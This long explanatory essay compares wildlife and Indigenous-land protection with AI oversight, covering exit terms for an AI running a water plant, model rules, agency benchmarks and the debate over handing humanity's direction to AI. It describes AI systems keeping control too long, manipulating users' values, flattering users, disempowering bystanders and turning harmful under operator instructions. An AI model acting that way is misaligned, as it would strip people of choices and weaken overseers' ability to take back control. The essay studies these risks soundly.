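The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent, but the declaration is not itself binding. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 binds countries that ratify it, but permits relocation without consent as an exceptional measure if the government follows set procedures. Botswana's Indigenous leaders want their government to adopt both. Even strong powers to refuse tend to have exceptions. Aboriginal landowners in Australia's Northern Territory can refuse mineral exploration on their land,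 but the federal government can override them in the national interest.

Giving every affected group a veto has risks. A few families could block a road that thousands of people need, and where several communities claim the same land, as Mbaiwa expects in Botswana, each might veto the others' plans. A sensible compromise is to require consent for the most serious steps, such as moving people from their homes, and consultation for the rest.

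When protectors only consult the people affected, their rules can also fail. The Boston University review describes how Canadian authorities set beluga hunting quotas that ignored what Inuit hunters knew about the whales. Many Inuit thought the quotas were unfair and scientifically unsound, and hunters exceeded them. The hunters had no formal power to reject the quotas, but the authorities couldn't enforce them without the hunters' cooperation.

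### Forests run by the people who use them

Communities sometimes protect the land themselves. In Nepal, about 18,000 local groups manage forests that the state still owns. Members decide when people may cut wood or graze animals, and they share the income. A government forest officer must approve each group's plan and can take the forest back if the group doesn't follow the plan.

Johan Oldekop and colleagues (2019) used satellite images and census data to compare areas of Nepal with more and less community forest management. They estimated that community management had reduced deforestation by 37% and poverty by 4.3%, relative to what would otherwise have happened. Groups that organise themselves may differ from those that don't in ways the researchers could not measure, but the estimates adjust for factors such as altitude, population and earlier poverty.

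Community management protected forests less well where poverty had been high at the start. It also burdened some members more than others. The economist Bina Agarwal reported in 2001 that community forestry groups in India and Nepal often excluded women from decisions in practice, even though women collected much of the firewood. When a group closed its forest so that the trees could recover, women had to walk further for fuel or cook with poorer substitutes. An outside protector that hears only from a community's leaders may never learn that the community is overriding some of its members.

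Still, the Nepali results are evidence against the assumption behind many removals, that people have to leave before nature can recover. The Boston University review found that removing people has harmed protected areas in several ways. Some areas lost species because residents' activities no longer kept the landscape varied. In others, more destructive outsiders moved in once no residents were there to notice them.

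### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have begun to consult the public on how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise it called collective alignment. The company asked roughly 1,000 people around the world to rank possible model answers to questions involving contested values, and to explain their choices. It then compared their preferences with the Model Spec, its written rules for its models.

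The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some of these, mainly as clarifications, and declined others. For example, participants were more willing than the company to let models write political material tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of mass political targeting. That may well have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it alone, since the participants could not block a rule or insist on one.

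Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and roughly half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles. It was about as capable as a model trained on the company's principles, and less biased on a standard test. Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to use in its commercial models, and later added one, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

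Both exercises were consultations, and each was more serious than just collecting suggestions, because the company published what people said and outsiders could compare it with what the company did. But 1,000 people are one in 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Nobody elected them, which is a good reason not to give them a veto over everyone else's chatbot, and also a reason not to treat their agreement as the public's consent.

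Users have sometimes changed a company's decision even though it hadn't consulted them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which some users had grown attached to. They protested, and within days the company restored it for subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. There was a case for retiring it, since running an old model for so few people costs money and GPT-4o had a history of flattering its users. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Their protests had kept the model available for six more months, but they had no right they could invoke when the company removed it again.

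## Reducing intervention and handing back control

OpenAI ended a service that some of its users still wanted, but wildlife protectors more often keep running protections they had hoped to end. When the US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, it expected officials to rescue a species, restore its habitat and then take it off the list. According to Davis (2024), nearly 1,700 species are still listed, and officials have removed just over 70 species because they had recovered and another 32 because they had gone extinct.

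### Why protection rarely ends

A conservation-reliant species is one that would decline again if people stopped managing it. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) reviewed the recovery plans for species listed under the Act and estimated that 84% were conservation-reliant and would need continuing care even after their numbers reached the official targets. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) gives the same figure, but only for listed species that have recovery plans. No later count seems to have replaced it, since *Is 'Conservation Reliance' a Life Sentence for Wildlife?* (Livingston, 2026) still cites it. The estimate is based on the care that the people who wrote the plans expected to provide, rather than on a test of which species decline without it.

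Species usually stay reliant on people because the original threat is still there. Black-footed ferrets live in prairie dog burrows on the Great Plains and eat little except prairie dogs. Zoos and agencies have bred more than 10,500 ferret kits since the mid-1980s, at about $6,000 each. But fleas carry plague through the prairie dog colonies, and on one reservation in South Dakota the colonies shrank from about 6,100 acres to barely 600 within three years. Breeding more ferrets doesn't get rid of the fleas, so biologists there still dust burrows with insecticide and vaccinate ferrets at night. Scott told Livingston that people will have to look after such a species permanently unless they can remove the threats to it.

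Removing the threat to a population can greatly increase its numbers. The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless Australian bird, was down to about 23 in the late 1970s. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inevitable fates?* that people got rid of the island's wild pigs and cats and bred woodhens for release, after which the population stayed at around 200 for decades. The island's rodents were also eradicated in 2019, and by 2024 there were 1,638 woodhens.

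A population can also come to need care because it has been small for so long. Florida panthers were so inbred by the early 1990s that managers brought in eight female cougars from Texas. The panthers recovered from a few dozen to around 200, but roads and housing still cut them off from other cougars, so they may need outside animals again. *Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance* argues that measures like this tend to promote reliance on intervention if they address only the effects of small population size.

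Protectors may also have their own reasons to keep intervening. The Heritage Foundation (2018), a conservative American think tank, suggested that the US Fish and Wildlife Service might be as interested in accumulating authority as in conservation. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's budget, since the ecologist David Wilcove told Livingston that recovery funding per species has fallen since the late 1990s after inflation, and an agency with too little money for each species has no need to invent work. The suspicion is more plausible for a single famous programme, whose staff have jobs and reputations tied to one animal. Managers may also be blamed for the next death if they step back, but are rarely blamed for intervening too long.

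### Doing less for the kākāpō

The kākāpō programme is a good test because its managers have started to reduce their intervention while the species is still critically endangered. The programme began in 1995 with 51 birds, and the population reached 252 in 2022. The birds did not breed again for four years, and by January 2026 the population had fallen to 236. Ninety chicks from the next breeding season survived long enough to be included in the official count, which reached 325 on 1 September, according to the New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026).

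The managers had practical reasons to intervene less. Brown (2026), in *Can these chunky ground-dwelling parrots survive on their own?*, reports that the population had more than doubled in ten years while the number of staff stayed the same. Government funding levelled off and then shrank, and a corporate sponsor and donors now cover the operating costs. Andrew Digby, the programme's science adviser, said of the parrots, "We can't hold their hands for the next few thousand years." The Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe that is the birds' caretaker, also wanted to restore the birds' *mauri*, or life force, which the tribe associates with wildness.

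The team used genetics to decide where to take risks. It rated each chick gold, silver, bronze or chalk according to how much its genes mattered to the species. One male, Blades, had fathered 22 chicks before staff moved him to an island with no females. If one of his chicks dies, the others still carry most of the same genes, but a chick from a rare line may be the only one with some of its family's genes. The team concentrated its care on the island where most of the gold and silver chicks hatched.

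| Island | Care in 2026 | Crop of rimu, the fruit that mothers feed to chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Whenua Hou | Artificial insemination, incubators, extra food and regular nest checks | Failed to ripen |
| Anchor Island | Natural mating; mothers incubated their own eggs and could raise two chicks | Abundant |
| Chalky Island | Almost none | Abundant |

This is a sensible way to protect the species, but it isn't for the good of the chalk chicks. A chick with common genes has as much to lose by dying as one with rare genes.

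The department had accepted in advance that more eggs and chicks might die. Its *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025), published months before the first egg was laid, gave that warning and announced fewer checks, more eggs left to hatch in nests and less extra food in some areas. Several chicks died when their nest on Anchor Island flooded, and seabirds called petrels killed two more on Whenua Hou, even though that island had the most care.

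Overall, the losses were small. Le360's *New Zealand’s endangered kākāpō population reaches 325 after record breeding season* (2026) reports that 79 females nested and laid 258 eggs. Of the 106 chicks that hatched, 90 (85%) lived to 150 days.

The managers wanted to learn how many chicks survive when people do less, but the season gave them only part of an answer. The islands with the least care also had the most food. If chicks on Anchor and Chalky did well, they may never have needed the help, or a rare glut of fruit may have made up for losing it. On Whenua Hou the team had to provide more food because the crop had failed. The managers also changed several things at once, so even a clear difference between islands would not show which kind of care mattered.

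A good season is also weak evidence of how the birds would do in a bad one. In 2019 a fungal disease killed nine birds during what had been a promising breeding season, and staff could respond because they were watching closely. Nobody knows how females and chicks would cope with stoats, small predators that probably still live on one of the islands the team is considering. Most females don't breed successfully until they are nearly in their teens, and males take longer, so it will be about a decade before anyone can tell whether chicks raised with little help make good parents.

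The department is also leaving a small number of chicks unnamed, as Ngāi Tahu had asked. So far this is mostly symbolic, because every kākāpō still carries a radio transmitter. Digby hopes to start removing some transmitters soon and eventually to survey an island every five years by testing the soil for kākāpō DNA. The birds are good at hiding (one went missing for 21 years after his transmitter failed), so without transmitters the team may not notice a decline for years.

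In late April, Digby was worried about a nest on Chalky Island at the edge of a 200-foot drop, and he told Brown that the team might have to let nature take its course. By early May, after "quite a bit of debate", rangers had spent days digging a new entrance to the burrow, where they found one plump chick. It is hard to blame them for helping a real chick when the benefit of leaving it alone was abstract. But the team was using the island to find out how the birds manage without help. One rescue hardly affects the results, but the team would learn nothing about this if it rescued every chick it worried about.

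### Gorillas that grew under guard

The case for intensive care is strong while a population is tiny. Smith and colleagues looked at 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild animals since 1950. Of the 51 that people helped directly, for example by controlling predators or breeding animals in captivity, 31 recovered to at least 100. Only two of the other 90 did. Conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, so helping the other species might achieve less, but the gap is very large. It is evidence for starting care, not for continuing it indefinitely, although many of the recovered species still depend on it.

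The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, are better evidence for continuing to intervene. All of them live in parks where rangers patrol and remove snares. Some groups are also habituated, meaning they have become used to people through repeated harmless contact. A team guards each habituated group every day, and vets treat gorillas with life-threatening injuries or illnesses.

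Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) found in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* that habituated groups grew by 4.1% a year from 1967 to 2008, while unhabituated groups shrank by 0.7% a year. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become about 200 in 17 years with the extra care, and about 89 without it.

To estimate how much the vets contributed, the team assumed that every one of the 112 treatments had saved a life. On that assumption, the habituated groups would have grown by 2.2% a year without the treatments, instead of 4.1%. The vets could therefore account for at most 1.9 percentage points, or 40%, of the 4.8-point difference in annual growth between the two kinds of group. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to better protection against poachers.

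They reached that conclusion by elimination, so it depends on whether they ruled out every other explanation. They adjusted for gorillas that moved between the two kinds of group. They found no sign that food supply or group size affected how well females bred, and their simulations suggested that chance could explain only a small part of the gap. But nobody had assigned the groups at random. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* notes that differences in vegetation may also have affected growth. *Dietary Variability Among Mountain Gorilla Groups Across Volcanoes National Park, Rwanda* suggests that gorillas in the slow-growing east of the Rwandan park may use more energy to get food. The guards may also have driven some poachers towards the unguarded groups, which would make guarding look more effective than it was. Even so, these problems would have to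 be very large to explain the whole gap.

Population growth later led to more infant killings. In *Violent encounters between social units*, Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues (2020) studied a closely monitored part of the population in Rwanda. From 2007 its three large groups began to split, and the number of groups tripled. Farms, volcanoes and other gorillas left them little room to move apart. Groups met about three times as often, and males often attack other groups' infants during these encounters. Infant killings rose from about 2 to 9 per 100 infants a year. Infants made up 22% of the gorillas, so the 7 extra killings per 100 infants cut annual population growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

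Growth in this part of the population fell from 5.05% in 2000 to 2.37% in 2017, though the 2017 figure is uncertain (range 0.38% to 4.35%). The infant killings account for 57% of the fall. *Cascading effects of social dynamics on the reproduction survival and population growth* reports that females' reproductive success was about 27% lower in 2007–2018 than in 1994–2006, partly because they changed groups more often and so bred later.

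These problems are a better argument for giving the gorillas more land than for withdrawing the guards, because the population was still growing. *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the last full count put the world population at 1,063 and that a new census suggests a further increase.

The care itself would also make withdrawal dangerous. Habituated gorillas have lost their fear of people, so they are easier to shoot once their guards have gone. In 2008, nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated groups in Rwanda, bringing the park service about $8 million. That money helps pay for the guards and gives local people a reason to want the gorillas alive, but it also gives the park service a reason never to ask whether a group could manage without guards. Robbins and colleagues recommend leaving some groups unhabituated. This limits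 the spread of human diseases and keeps some gorillas from becoming dependent on guards.

### How to withdraw

A protector should decide what would justify withdrawal before it becomes attached to intervening. A population target isn't enough, since numbers may be high only because of the care. The protector should also specify what must happen to the threat and how well the population must do during a trial without help. For the piping plover, an American shorebird, one official recovery goal requires landowners to agree to continue conservation measures after the bird leaves the list of protected species, according to *Separating Proactive Conservation from Species Listing Decisions*. This allows legal protection to end while the bird still receives the help it needs.

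Care should then shrink in stages, ideally one kind at a time, and monitoring should shrink last. *Estimating population extinction thresholds with categorical classification trees for Louisiana black bears* argues that monitoring can be lighter after recovery as long as it would still reliably detect a decline. For the kākāpō, this would mean cutting nest checks and supplementary food well before removing most of the transmitters. A soil survey every five years could miss an epidemic that began a month after the previous survey.

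A comparison group would show whether the care still matters. The kākāpō team could keep giving full care to chicks with rare genes and choose at random which of the others get help on each island. That would separate the effect of care from the effect of the fruit crop. But one season would probably produce too few chicks. Suppose 85% of chicks survive with help and 70% without. Even if the team had split all 106 of the 2026 chicks evenly between the two groups, a standard statistical test would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The team would have to combine data from several breeding seasons, which come two to four years apart.

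Managers also need a rule for when to resume intervention. Delay can be fatal. People knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was in trouble, and it went extinct while they hesitated. But if managers stepped in after every setback, they would never hand back control, so the rule has to allow for ordinary bad luck. Kākāpō numbers fell by 16 between the 2022 peak and January 2026, or roughly 2% a year. At that rate, a population of 325 would lose about six birds in a typical year, and 12 or more by chance in only about one year in 50. Twelve deaths in a year would be a reasonable trigger, though managers might need to raise it in years with many young birds, which probably die more often. The rule should also specify which kind of care will resume and when managers will try withdrawing it again. It should cover cases like the chick on the cliff, so that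 rangers don't have to settle the principle while they are worrying about a particular bird.

Finally, someone other than the protector should judge whether the conditions are met, because a protector can keep control too long or give it up too early. The Heritage Foundation accused the Fish and Wildlife Service of wanting more authority, but also of exaggerating its successes by counting species as recovered when they should never have been listed. Zellmer (2020) calls the agency's record "spotty" in court cases where it had to defend replacing the Act's protection with other arrangements. Courts are slow and judges are rarely biologists, but courts can make an agency show its evidence. Ngāi Tahu provide a similar check from inside the kākāpō programme, where they have pressed for less interference.

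### Writing an exit into an AI system's authority

People could write most of this procedure into the authority they give an AI system. In the town whose water supply an AI system runs, the council could grant that authority for two years and let it lapse unless councillors voted to renew it. The contract could require staff to run the plant by hand for a shift each month, then for a day, then for a week, and it could keep one pumping station under human control for comparison. If the pressure fell below a stated level during a manual shift, the system could take over for up to 24 hours. Outside an emergency, it should come back only when people ask for it. The town's staff can ask for help, unlike kākāpō, whose managers have to decide for them.

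These terms become weaker if only the system is competent to judge how things are going. The council can still tell when the expiry date has passed, but if nobody else can run the plant, it has to choose between renewing the contract and having no water. The pressure rule works only if the council has its own gauges and doesn't have to rely on the system's readings. The comparison works only while some stations still have people who can run them.

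A promise to hand back control "when the staff are ready" would be worthless, because the system would decide what counts as ready. Even an honest system could get this wrong if it recorded every mistake the staff made during their shifts but had no measure of what the town loses when they stop practising.

Independent judgement is the hardest part to preserve. People can often check a result that they couldn't have produced. A laboratory can test tap water without knowing how to run the treatment plant, and residents know when the taps are dry. Such checks are less useful for slow damage, such as corroding pipes, and even less useful if the system's job is to look after people's welfare, because people disagree about what a good result would be. A second AI system could check the first, but it might make the same mistakes, and if the two disagreed, somebody would still have to decide which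 to believe.

The town therefore needs to write these terms, and train people who can enforce them, before it hands over the plant. If it waits, it might need the system's help even to understand what it is asking for. Handing humanity's direction over to AI would be much riskier in this respect, because AI's control would be lasting and no outside party could end it. By contrast, the Fish and Wildlife Service answers to courts, and the council can at least hire engineers from another town.

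## Designing AI that looks after people without taking over their choices

An expiry date limits how long an AI system keeps its authority, but doesn't determine how it treats people in the meantime. Developers try to shape that partly through written rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which it uses to train Claude. OpenAI's equivalent for the models behind ChatGPT is the Model Spec.

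### Rules for warning, refusing and stepping in

Suppose an experienced climber asks a chatbot to help her plan a winter climb alone. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, when an activity is legal and dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. So it can warn her about avalanches and then help with the route. OpenAI also lets its models voice concerns, but tells them not to preach and forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. When a request is ambiguous, a model may assume that the user values things like truth and self-improvement, but it may not use that assumption to override what she has asked for.

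Both companies are stricter when someone might die. OpenAI forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm. Anthropic requires Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business running the chatbot has told it to stick to other topics. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help only if she shows no signs of being at risk. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles that put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals. Some adults will get the teenage rules too, because OpenAI uses age prediction to decide who is under 18.

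Few of these rules permit an override in the strict sense. If a chatbot refuses to plan the climb, the climber can still go, perhaps with a worse plan. The same refusal would be an override if the system controlled her bank account or her car. The companies wrote most of their rules on personal risk with conversations in mind, and "err on the side of autonomy" is a much more demanding rule for a system that can lock a door.

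The clearest permission to override a user's choices is in OpenAI's statements about what its staff may do. In August 2025 the company said that reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. This is close to the principle that John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859), that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, a limit he did not apply to children.

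The rules are weak where they leave so much to the model's judgement. Anthropic accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection, which is sensible because someone who asks for working code may not want a programming lesson. But Claude has to guess what she would endorse, and a protector can easily guess in its own favour, as Nussbaum's claim that the animals in a Kyrgyz park would choose their zones shows.

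By another of Anthropic's tests, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. A user can partly apply this test by asking Claude why it recommended something, although she then has to trust the answer.

### Measuring support for agency

A developer can write good rules and still train a model that breaks them, so researchers have begun to test what models do. *HumanAgencyBench*, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released in September 2025, covers six kinds of behaviour.

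| Dimension | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing facts that would change the answer |
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps without trying to change values the user has expressed |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false belief that the request depends on |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user |
| Encourage learning | Helps a user who wants to learn to work out the answer |
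| Maintain social boundaries | Doesn't act as a substitute for a friend or partner |

The team had AI models write the test messages and screen out unsuitable ones, because writing thousands by hand would be slow. They kept 500 for each dimension. Another model marks the assistants' answers against a rubric, taking points off for particular faults. For example, if a user asks whether to leave her husband, an assistant that simply tells her to leave should lose points for making the decision for her.

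The team found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between dimensions. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better, and neither did models with more training in following instructions, so developers probably can't count on general progress to improve support for agency.

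Anthropic's split result is a reason to distrust the overall score. A model that scores 9 on five dimensions and 3 on value manipulation averages 8, which beats a model that scores 7 on everything. But a user with unusual values might be better off with the second model.

People can also reasonably disagree about what deserves a high score. A user with a deadline may find a clarifying question annoying, and an assistant that corrects a user's false belief might also change her values. The tests use single messages, but dependence builds up over months. A model could leave every major decision to a user who, over a year, stops discussing those decisions with anyone else.

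*HumaneBench*, which the group Building Humane Technology released two months later, tests how easily a developer's customer can turn off a model's good behaviour. It gives each model 800 realistic scenarios under three conditions: no instructions, instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and instructions to disregard it. The models scored better when told to put wellbeing first, but roughly two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it. This matters because most businesses that use a model write their own instructions for it, and some profit from keeping people online.

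Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026. But the tests are easy to repeat, and there is more reason to repeat them because the disempowerment study found that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude had become more common.

### Rewarding a system for keeping options open

A developer could also give a system a goal other than the person's welfare. One candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. In symbols, a person's empowerment in situation *s* is

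E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here *A* is what she does over the next few steps and *S′* is the situation she ends up in. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer would learn about the result from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose among her actions. If her actions always have predictable results, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach.

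Suppose Maya uses a wheelchair and lives on the fourth floor of a building with a broken lift. In the next hour she can reach four places, all in her flat, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an assistant repairs the lift and she can reach 16 places, her empowerment rises to 4 bits. The idea is attractive because the assistant doesn't need information about where Maya wants to go. A system that tries to infer people's goals can go badly wrong if it leaves one out, as happened when the robot treated its owner's love of scenery as an error.

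Control also depends on reliability. A switch with two settings, heating and cooling, gives Maya 1 bit of control if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if it does the opposite of what she chose one time in ten. An assistant with this objective would have a reason to fix the unreliable switch, even though both settings were already available.

In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested an AI assistant in a computer game in which people land a spacecraft. The assistant helped players by keeping the craft in states where they could still steer it, without guessing where they wanted to land.

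An assistant that expands Maya's options can also limit her neighbours' options. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner built simple simulated worlds that a person shares with an assistant and a bystander. They found that training the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment could significantly reduce the bystander's influence over the world and the rewards the bystander could earn. The assistant's objective didn't count the bystander's options, so training didn't discourage this.

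When the researchers had the assistant maximise the two people's combined empowerment, it disempowered the bystander less, but the user earned less reward. That trade-off is probably worthwhile, but adding up two people's empowerment doesn't fully protect either of them. Suppose the assistant can power Maya's lift only by putting a generator in front of Ben's door. Ben could reach two places, his flat and the street, and now he can reach only his flat. Maya gains 2 bits and Ben loses 1. The total rises from 3 bits to 4, so the assistant traps Ben in his home. A rule against lowering anyone's empowerment below some minimum would prevent this, but people would have to choose the minimum.

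The formula also ignores what the options are worth. It gives 16 identical broom cupboards the same score as a school, a café and 14 friends' houses. Because it rewards open options, it also gives a system a reason to discourage people from closing them. Someone who has a child or joins a monastery gives up many possible futures, often for good reasons, and an assistant that kept trying to preserve those futures would also be paternalistic. Nussbaum's short list of opportunities avoids some of these problems, because people decide in advance which options matter.

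A system can also score well by making people depend on it. If Maya can reach 16 places with an AI-run taxi but only four without it, the system gets credit for all 16. A designer could instead score the options she would have with the system switched off. The system would then score higher by getting the lift repaired or teaching her to arrange transport herself.

### When a system does exactly what people intend

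Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can faithfully do what people intend and still change what they intend, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. They conclude that doing what people intend is not enough, though it would satisfy many safety researchers.

Mitelut and colleagues claim that a system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reduce their agency because of its design. A person with a few predictable aims is much easier to satisfy than one with many possible aims, so the system can reduce agency without seeking power or deceiving anyone. They add that people may not notice, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

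Their simulations use temporal-difference learning, a method in which a system repeatedly adjusts its estimate of how good something is. In its simplest form the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where α sets how quickly the system learns. Here is an invented case. Nadia likes Thai and Italian food equally, and her assistant starts with an estimate of 0.6 for both. Her first Thai meal happens to be poor and scores 0.2. If α is 0.5, the estimate for Thai food falls to 0.4. Her Italian meal scores 0.6, so that estimate stays where it is. If the assistant always recommends whatever has the higher estimate, and Nadia always agrees, she may never eat Thai food again. The assistant has followed her wishes every evening, and one bad meal has permanently narrowed what she does.

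A designer can reduce this problem by making the assistant occasionally try other options, though that works less well if Nadia's tastes have changed by then. Mitelut and colleagues report that in their simulations a system could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

A system's small influence on a person's tastes can outweigh larger random influences if it always pushes the same way. Suppose the rest of life moves her tastes by one unit a day in a random direction, and the system moves them by a twentieth of a unit a day in a constant direction. After 1,600 days, the random pushes will have mostly cancelled out, moving her tastes about 40 units from where they began, while the system will have moved them 80.

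None of this shows that real systems will behave the same way. A simple simulation can show only that something is possible, and friends, boredom and advertisers also pull people in other directions. "Will tend to" therefore seems too strong, but the risk is serious enough that a developer should measure it.

Mitelut and colleagues want developers to treat preserving agency as a separate objective, so that a system can't trade it away for economic gains. They also suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. The limits are more practical, because the separate objective requires working out how every action affects everyone's future agency, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations. But a system would then be judging how much freedom it had left people, and if it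 judged wrongly, they might be in a poor position to object.

### Letting people choose what the system helps them become

*Positive Alignment* offers a more optimistic approach. Laukkonen and colleagues grant that developers have become good at preventing some kinds of harm. Early language models rejected almost no harmful requests, and current ones reject more than 97%. But the researchers compare this work to whack-a-mole, in which developers fix flattery, then distraction, then confident falsehoods, sometimes only after each has hurt people. They hope a model trained to support flourishing would avoid many of these faults at once.

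The proposal to train AI to help people flourish is modeled on positive psychology, which studies wellbeing rather than illness. Psychologists have found that building people's strengths can also reduce psychiatric symptoms. This makes the proposal plausible, but findings about patients can't show that a model trained this way would flatter people less. Testing that would require comparing two otherwise similar models, one trained to help people flourish and one not.

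Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that holds them to long-term aims. Communities could adapt models to their own values, and many bodies would share oversight, so that no single institution could impose its view.

A gambler in Britain can sign up to GAMSTOP, which bars her from licensed online betting sites for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early. If she tries to bet in the third month, the scheme blocks her against her wishes at that moment, but with her earlier consent. An AI assistant could offer the same arrangement for spending or late-night use.

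This is an attractive way to reconcile welfare with autonomy, because a person can consent in advance to something she will later resist. It is acceptable largely because she started it, it covers only one activity, and it ends on a known date. Without those limits, the same reasoning could justify a great deal of interference. A system might block her from buying wine for the rest of her life on the grounds that she once told it she wanted to be healthy.

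### The handover debate

Some people would go much further and give AI lasting control, a proposal known as handover. Its best-known defence is the essayist Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue the goals people intend, might serve those interests best if they were in charge.

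Alexander describes five versions, including President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman. In the one he calls God, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him asking why they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If such an AI understood everyone's interests better than people do, and cared about them as much, keeping people in charge would mean accepting deaths it could have prevented.

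An article from Forethought, a research group, makes a related case for handing off to AI systems that reflect carefully on philosophy. It argues that such systems would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make terrible moral mistakes. History gives this argument some support, since respected people defended slavery for centuries. But the AI systems would have to be good at ethics, and people would struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar moral conclusion was an insight or an error.

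Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist, published her case against handing control of civilisation to AI on 11 November. In such a world, people would live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would get to consent to the change. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, and asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

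Her essay begins with someone at a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, as does a higher share of people in core roles at the companies. She bases the estimate on conversations rather than a survey, so it could easily be far from the true figure.

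In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball also objects to the resignation Teslo describes. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, but he was giving his own views, which he first presented in a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued there that people in the industry agree on a future in which AI sidelines humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

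On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people). People who hold this view argue, for example, that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

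Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei argued AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, such as helping to build its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

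The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, including a 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". Mills's report makes clear that he was talking about who would lead research teams, which makes the remark less alarming than it sounds on its own. She also reports that he has said people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. In its constitution, Anthropic calls for extreme caution about giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power and wants to avoid such decisions now where possible, which leaves the question open for later.

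Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees about Amodei and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

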